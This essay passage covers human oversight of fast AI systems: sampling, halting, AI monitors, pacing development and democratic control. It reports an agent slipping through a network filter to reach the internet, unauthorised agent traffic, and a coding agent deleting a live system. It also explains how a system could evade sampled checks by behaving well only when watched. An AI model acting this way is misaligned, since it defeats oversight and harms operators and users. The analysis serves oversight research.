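Sampling is therefore quite a good way to find out whether a system can be trusted. If a system misbehaves in 1% of its acts, reviewers will probably find out within the hour, and its owner can then stop using it or retrain it. But on average, the reviewers will miss about 40 bad acts before they see one. If those acts are rude emails, the owner can apologise to the recipients. If a single bad act would wipe out a hospital's records, the reviewers have a 2.4% chance of seeing it, and only after the records are gone.

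The sample also has to be unpredictable. A system that could predict which acts people would check could behave well in those and badly in the rest. People could improve their chances of catching bad behavior by focusing their checks on the riskiest acts, such as large payments, but that would give the system a reason to keep its payments small.

### Halting

Once somebody finds a problem, the next concern is how quickly they can stop the system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes how the company contains and monitors its models, including a central system for tracking and stopping those that run on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system stops model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

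For a mind at k = 1,000, 35 seconds is 9.7 subjective hours, more than a working day. GPT-5.6 Sol, which can produce 750 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, could write about 20,000 words in those 35 seconds.

OpenAI also built the system to stop model output if the control system fails. Trains have used the same idea since the nineteenth century. In George Westinghouse's automatic air brake, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train.

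However, the halt time leaves out everything that happens before the decision. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the network filter around its test environment and began sending questions to a chatbot on the public internet. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the timeline:

| Stage | Calendar time | Subjective time at k = 1,000 |
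|---|---|---|
| First successful question to alert | about 12 minutes | 8 days |
| Alert to a staff member acknowledging it | 3 minutes | 2 days |
| Acknowledgement to the end of the run | about 2 hours 27 minutes | 102 days |

The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, so staff ended it by hand. With a working 30-minute rule and a 35-second halt, the incident would have lasted at most about 43 minutes from the first question, or a month at k = 1,000. An instant halt would have shortened that by less than 2%. Faster detection and a faster decision would help much more.

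People have trouble deciding what to do when they don't understand what they are looking at. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital began sending millions of unintended orders because of a fault in newly installed software. Its engineers spent about 45 minutes looking for the fault while the software kept trading, and the firm lost more than $460 million. At one point the engineers removed the new code from the servers where it was working properly, which made things worse.

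An automatic trigger, like the one that paused futures trading in the 2010 flash crash, would have saved Knight most of that money because nobody would have had to diagnose the problem first. But somebody has to choose the trigger in advance, and OpenAI's incident shows that it also has to work. Halting a system also doesn't undo its earlier actions, such as payments, or stop programs it has started on other people's computers.

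### AI monitors

A monitor that runs as fast as the system it watches can look at all 10,000 acts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such monitor. A model trained for long tasks had failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered, so the company paused internal access to it and then built the monitor. It tracks all of the model's work in a session, because steps that look harmless individually can together get around a restriction. If it detects signs of this, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the alarm was false and the work should continue.

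A monitor that selects which acts people review makes oversight much more manageable. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful acts and 1% of harmless ones, and the system holds every flagged act until somebody has checked it. At 10,000 acts an hour, there are about 100 false alarms, which take 8.3 hours of reviewers' time, so twenty people can easily keep up. They have up to a 90% chance of stopping a single irreversible act before it happens. If they checked a sample of acts instead, they would have only a 2.4% chance of noticing it, and by then it would already have happened.

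The 90% figure holds only if the reviewer makes the right decision. If only one act in 10,000 is harmful, more than 99% of the flags are false, and a reviewer who has clicked "continue" a hundred times in a morning may well click it again when a flag is real. Airport screeners have a similar problem because very few bags contain guns. Their X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into some of the scans, which keeps the screeners alert and lets supervisors count how many they miss. A company could plant fake misconduct among the flags for the same reasons.

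The monitor also has to become more accurate as the system gets faster. At 100,000 acts an hour, a 1% rate of false alarms produces about 1,000 an hour, four times what twenty people can check. The rate would have to fall below 0.24% for them to keep up.

AI monitors can miss unexpected kinds of misconduct, share the blind spots of the systems they watch, or be untrustworthy themselves. They can also be expensive. According to eWeek, OpenAI's expanded monitoring takes about 20% extra computing, which is a lot of money for a company that spends billions on computing but very little compared with the cost of 3,500 reviewers.

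### Whether to slow down

All these methods take the system's speed as given. People could instead run each system more slowly, or release new and more capable systems less often. Public argument in 2026 has mostly been about new releases. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right. Others in the industry replied that companies should concentrate on good engineering and let independent evaluators check it.

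The case for slowing down is that people have control only while they can still change the outcome. Rosenbacke and colleagues give an example from OpenAI, where engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A company that released a new model every month would have released two more by then.

They suggest that developers publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review that it had defined beforehand. They worry about "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next generation before anyone has settled the important doubts about the last, but they don't claim that checking must be quicker than building. For example, if building takes three months and checking takes four, a company will have built twelve generations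 after three years and checked nine. If AI then halves the building time and checking time stays the same, the company will build 24 in the next three years and again check nine.

A second review team would help, since two teams can check two models at once. But the first team's findings may matter for the design of the next model, and they would still take four months to arrive.

The main argument against slowing down is competition. If one company pauses while the others continue, it could lose years of work and its place among the leaders, and the world would be no safer. Still, companies do sometimes accept short pauses. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to a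 security incident involving its models and early evidence that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI paused again for less than two weeks after the September incident. These pauses show that a company will stop briefly after a specific scare, but not that it would accept a permanent disadvantage.

Running systems at human pace would be a very large handicap. A firm whose twenty reviewers must approve every action completes 240 actions an hour, while a rival that requires no approval completes 10,000, about 42 times as many. If the firm is defending a network, it may lose the network, since an intruder can keep acting while the firm waits for approvals.

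Slowing the system's thinking to human speed would not solve the problem by itself, because a thousand copies performing ten acts an hour each would still perform 10,000. The limit would have to apply to the total number of acts, which would remove most of the reason for having the system. Checking even ten acts takes 50 minutes, so an owner who limited the system to ten an hour would save almost no labour.

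If every firm had to observe the same speed limit, none would lose customers to a faster rival. Nobody runs the AI industry the way an exchange runs its market, so governments would have to agree on the limit and enforce it. They could police the speed of publicly sold models fairly easily, because any customer can time a model. They would need inspectors to check what companies do with their own best systems, which is much harder to see. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rivals have accepted inspectors before, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors into their missile sites.

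### Human pace for what nobody can undo

One compromise is to let systems run at full speed but make irreversible acts wait for a person. Checking a sample of acts works well enough when people can correct the mistakes it misses, but it does little to prevent a single mistake that can't be undone. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly say that people can control an irreversible decision only before it takes effect.

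*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) divides decisions by risk. AI would handle routine work such as data entry by itself. It could propose moderate-risk decisions under mandatory human supervision, and people would make the final decision about high-risk acts such as operating a surgical robot or using a weapon. Liu and Xu put content moderation in the middle group. If a social network makes a million moderation decisions a day and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour shifts. For most of these decisions, checking a sample and hearing appeals would be enough, because the network can easily reverse them by restoring a deleted post.

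If 1% of the 10,000 acts are irreversible, then 100 an hour need approval, and about eight people can handle them. The compromise can still slow the work a lot. A mind at k = 1,000 gets through 100 acts in 36 seconds. If one of them has to wait five minutes for approval and the next act depends on it, the hundred take 336 seconds, about nine times as long. The mind loses much less time if it has other work to do while it waits.

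Systems should therefore allow as few irreversible actions as possible. Amazon's cloud service, for example, waits at least seven days before deleting an encryption key, because everything locked with that key may become unreadable forever. The customer can cancel during that time, so a person can still save a key days after a program carelessly orders its deletion in a millisecond. More safeguards of this kind might have helped Amazon itself in December 2025. Bollinger and colleagues describe how a coding agent there, given a routine bug to fix, decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

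The hardest part is deciding beforehand which acts are irreversible. Deleting a database obviously belongs on the list, but sending a question to a chatbot probably doesn't, even though nobody can take back the information in it. Small acts can also add up. A system allowed to sell one share without asking may be able to sell a million, one at a time. Banks deal with this by limiting both the size of each card payment and the daily total. The owner of a fast system could set similar limits, but only on things that somebody has thought to count.

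Rivals may accept a rule for a few irreversible acts more readily than a general speed limit, because it restricts them less. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up much, since both have missile submarines that can wait for an order. The agreement has no inspectors, so each side has to trust the other to comply.

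## Whether slower humans can keep a political voice

Leaders can agree that a person must approve certain acts, but in a democracy voters also need some control over the leaders. They get most of that control through elections, which come every few years. If fast minds do much of a government's work between elections, people could keep all their current rights, including the vote, and still have little influence over what happens.

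### Voting after the decision

In December 2008, Chicago's council agreed to lease the city's parking meters to private investors for 75 years. Advisers had spent months preparing the deal, but the council voted on it two days after the mayor announced it. The city's inspector general later calculated that Chicago had received about $974 million less than the lease was worth. Voters chose a new mayor in 2011, but the lease still had more than 70 years to run.

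Chicago did this at human speed. A team of advisers at k = 1,000 could do six months of preparation in about four and a half hours. A government with such a team could tie its successors to many more contracts in one term, if it found enough investors to sign them.

Fast parties also gain by writing the first draft, because whoever drafts a bill chooses the options that legislators see. In December 2020 the US Congress passed a 5,593-page spending bill within hours of receiving the final text. At two minutes a page, one person would need more than a week without sleep to read it. A language model can read a bill that long in minutes and point out the surprising parts, so AI could help legislators as long as they can trust the summary.

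People can object to many proposed rules in public consultations, but a fast party can bury their objections. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, a rule against internet providers favouring some websites over others, and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student who supported the rule had sent 7.7 million of them, and a campaign funded by broadband companies had sent 8.5 million opposing the rule.

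Many of those comments repeated the same few texts, which made them easier to spot, but a language model can make every comment different. Suppose ten officials each read 100 comments a day for 30 working days, or 30,000 in all. At the 750 tokens per second that GPT-5.6 Sol reaches on Cerebras chips, one copy could write that many 500-word comments in about seven and a half hours. If 500 real people also write in, their comments make up 1.6% of the total.

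Officials could accept one comment from each verified person, or use AI to sort the comments, though whoever built the sorting system would then influence which objections they saw. A panel of randomly chosen citizens is harder to flood because lobbyists can't add members to it, though they could still try to influence the evidence it hears. In Ireland, 99 randomly chosen citizens spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 discussing the country's abortion law, and in 2018 voters approved the constitutional change they had recommended.

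Courts may also rule too late to matter. In June 2015 the US Supreme Court found that the Environmental Protection Agency should have considered costs before limiting mercury from power stations. By then most power stations had already installed the equipment needed to comply, so the ruling came too late to save their owners the expense. The agency later issued limits on carbon dioxide, and the court suspended them in February 2016, before any court had decided whether they were lawful.

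Suspending an act while judges consider it works well against a faster opponent, but the judges have to hear about the act first. Even if they need only a day to issue the order, a mind at k = 1,000 has 2.7 subjective years to finish the act. The law would have to require advance notice of irreversible acts.

### Deadlines in subjective time

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will give large AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, describes a British bill that would require essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours.

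| Institution | Calendar time | At k = 10 | At k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British bill: reporting a serious cyberattack | 24 hours | 10 days | 2.7 years |
| New York: reporting an AI incident | 72 hours | 30 days | 8.2 years |
| California: reporting an AI incident | 15 days | 5 months | 41 years |
| Switzerland: collecting signatures against a new law | 100 days | 2.7 years | 274 years |
| One US presidential term | 4 years | 40 years | 4,000 years |
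| UN talks before drafting on autonomous weapons | 13 years | 130 years | 13,000 years |

These figures can make the reporting deadlines look worse than they are. If a developer halts a system within 35 seconds, the system does nothing for the rest of the 72 hours. The 8.2 years matter only if the system, or a stolen copy of it, keeps running.

But neither state's reporting deadline starts running until the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI took two months to understand its agents' unauthorised network traffic, which would have been more than 160 subjective years at k = 1,000. Noticing sooner would have saved much more time than cutting New York's deadline from three days to one. Officials also need time to read a report and decide what to do.

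### Thirteen years in Geneva

On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of talks, countries at a UN conference agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human control. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they aim to reach a possible accord by 2028 but have not promised to make it binding. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer, the ambassador of Brazil, one of seven countries that had proposed full negotiations.

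Disagreement between states, more than slow thinking, caused the delay. According to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference decides by consensus among 128 countries, so any one of them can block an agreement. A diplomat at k = 1,000 could have drafted a treaty on the first morning but would still have had to wait 13 years for Russia.

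Diplomats can move much faster when they leave out the countries that object. In 1996 members of the same weapons convention failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel landmines. Canada then invited willing governments to write a treaty elsewhere, and about 14 months later 122 countries signed it, though the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might put pressure on the countries outside it, but it would not bind the armies most likely to build the fastest weapons.

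### When a government no longer needs its people

Governments listen to people partly because of elections, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments' need for people may matter even more. States have educated citizens and extended their rights partly because they needed them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Governments also depend on police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI systems did these jobs and produced most of the tax revenue, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens.

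Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law was. Protest would also lose much of its force against a state that could predict it and didn't need the protesters' labor.

This argument requires neither a sudden takeover nor fast machines. A machine that worked no faster than a clerk but cost a tenth as much would still replace the clerk. But speed makes the loss of influence quicker and harder to reverse. Governments that wait for human approval fall behind their rivals, and persuasive but harmful ideas can spread before people learn to recognise them. Kulveit and colleagues call these learned defences cultural "antibodies" and point out that people have needed decades to develop some against spam and online propaganda.

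Their best evidence comes from "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. These governments tend to be less responsive to citizens. Norway is an exception, but it was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still needs Norwegians to do most of the work. So oil money alone need not end democracy, but there is no example yet of a government that needs hardly any workers.

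Giving people money would not fully solve the problem. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend for their living on a state that no longer needed their taxes. People who lived on investments would still need the state to protect their property.

Kulveit and colleagues are right only if AI replaces nearly all human work, including policing and soldiering; governments listen to people mainly because they need them, rather than out of habit or respect for the law; and people let the change happen while they can still stop it.

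Petr Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, doubts that people would let themselves lose influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he complains that the account includes feedback that worsens the loss but none that slows it, such as people noticing and organising. He expects serious social conflict before AI has replaced everyone, set off by the expectation that it will. Some signs of resistance have already appeared. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a survey in which 57% of Americans opposed having a data centre built in their community.

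People can organise quickly, too. Poland's Solidarity union gained around ten million members in about a year after the strikes of August 1980. But its power came from strikes, which would not have worried a government whose shipyards ran without workers. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the next few years, while most people still have jobs. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies would use their growing profits to influence policy and public opinion, so waiting would make resistance harder.

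### Rules that make fast parties wait

People with more confidence in institutions can point to laws that already make governments wait for voters. Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution only by passing the same text twice, with a general election in between, so even a prime minister with a thousand fast advisers would have to wait for the election. In Switzerland, 50,000 voters can force a referendum on a new federal law by signing a petition within 100 days.

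These rules work because a fast party can't act until the slow body agrees. Without that requirement, waiting periods don't protect the public. The veto in Geneva has the opposite effect because autonomous weapons are legal until somebody bans them, so delay helps the countries that build them.

A legislature can create a need for human approval. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, however quickly the company's scientists work. An AI developer could likewise need a licence before training a very capable model. Such rules delay things people want, and a medicine that arrives a year late can't help patients who died during that year.

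Such rules also need narrow exceptions for emergencies. Swiss lawmakers can bring an urgent law into force immediately, but if enough voters petition against it, the law lapses after a year unless a referendum approves it. Germany's constitution had a much looser exception in 1933. The day after a fire at the Reichstag, the president used it to suspend freedom of speech and assembly by decree. The dictatorship that followed lasted twelve years and never formally repealed the constitution.

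Fast technology could produce one emergency after another. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, describes a rush in October 2026 to deal with serious software flaws that AI had found. He expects more such emergencies to overlap, and much AI policy to come out of them. If there is an emergency every month, a waiting period that can be waived in emergencies may hardly ever apply.

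Somebody also has to enforce the rules. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) opens with James Madison's question of whether people can trust written limits, which he called "parchment barriers," against the spirit of power. Madison's answer was to divide power among bodies that each had a reason to resist the others. That division would be a weaker safeguard if the president, the legislature and the courts all took advice from copies of the same AI model.

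### A fast representative for every citizen

Citizens could instead use AI delegates, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, to argue for their interests and keep up with fast competitors. A delegate could read all 5,593 pages of a bill, notice that one clause would close its citizen's local clinic, and object before the vote.

A delegate would have to know what the person it represented wanted, including on subjects she had never thought about. If she talked to it for an hour a month, a delegate at k = 1,000 would work for 83 subjective years between conversations. It would also have to serve her rather than the company that made it. If three companies supplied most of the delegates, a hidden bias in one company's model could shift the positions of millions of people in the same direction.

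Delegates would need to be about as fast as the systems lobbyists use. That could be expensive, because AI companies charge extra for speed. Public funding could give everybody the same basic service, but a wealthy firm could still buy something faster.

Legislators would also have to listen. If fifty million delegates each sent in a comment, they would themselves flood the consultation. The delegates would probably have to bargain with one another first, then give legislators a short list of points on which the citizens they represent disagreed.

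The safest arrangement would combine delegates with a waiting period. The delegates would negotiate quickly, and people or their elected representatives would then have several months to approve or reject the result. They would still choose among options that fast minds had written, but they could ask rival delegates to look for tricks. Kulveit and colleagues also want faster and more representative democratic processes, but they doubt that direct democracy would necessarily serve people better, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful cultural shifts.

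### The dispute of November 2026

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it can do so safely. They argue that if AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it would be irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to using self-driving cars more once evidence shows they are safer than human drivers.

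Mills cited several past remarks by Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei favoured turning "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

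Leaders of rival companies objected to the idea, mostly without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro.

Ball thinks many people in the industry expect AI to take over the running of society because they consider it inevitable, not because they want it. He calls this the "silent consensus" and rejects it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation that fits his description. Someone who builds AI at a large company told Ruxandra Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option and thought it much better than everyone dying.

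The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, reports a lecture in which Ball argued that people who hold this view would have expected far more unemployment by now if they had known what today's AI could do. That is some evidence that they overestimate how quickly people will lose influence, but not that people will keep it. Ball conceded that many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones.

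Amodei replied the day the Axios report appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said AI should not build its own successors without meaningful human supervision, because its abilities could then grow too fast for people to control or adapt to.

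Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. Axios stood by its story, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

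Amodei, Altman and Wang all say publicly that people should stay in charge, and all three work for companies that automate more and more work. They still have to decide when completing tasks becomes governing, and speed makes that harder. In the mid-2010s, Australia's government automated the comparison of welfare recipients' reported earnings with averaged tax records. Staff had handled about 20,000 cases a year, and the new system, later known as Robodebt, sent about that many letters a week. The calculation behind each letter was simple, but hundreds of thousands of people had to prove that they did not owe money. In 2019 the government conceded in court that debts based only on such averages were unlawful.

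### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, five days after Amodei's reply, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and said that elected governments should shape its future. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, this would have four aims:

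- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first aim is the hardest to meet. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute finds "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. The proposal also doesn't yet specify how quickly people must be able to step in, and even a one-day delay would be far too long for a mind at k = 1,000.

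The G20 has far fewer members than the weapons conference in Geneva, and its members include the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. But like the conference, it works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Amodei himself wrote in September that the stronger forms of global agreement were unlikely.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also looked at fifty older safeguards, including referees in sport and second signatures on payments. Almost all of them began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Britain could start the same way, by buying AI for its hospitals and ministries only from companies that let the AI Security Institute test their models. That would give the institute some influence over the systems companies want to sell, but much less over the unreleased systems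 they use themselves.
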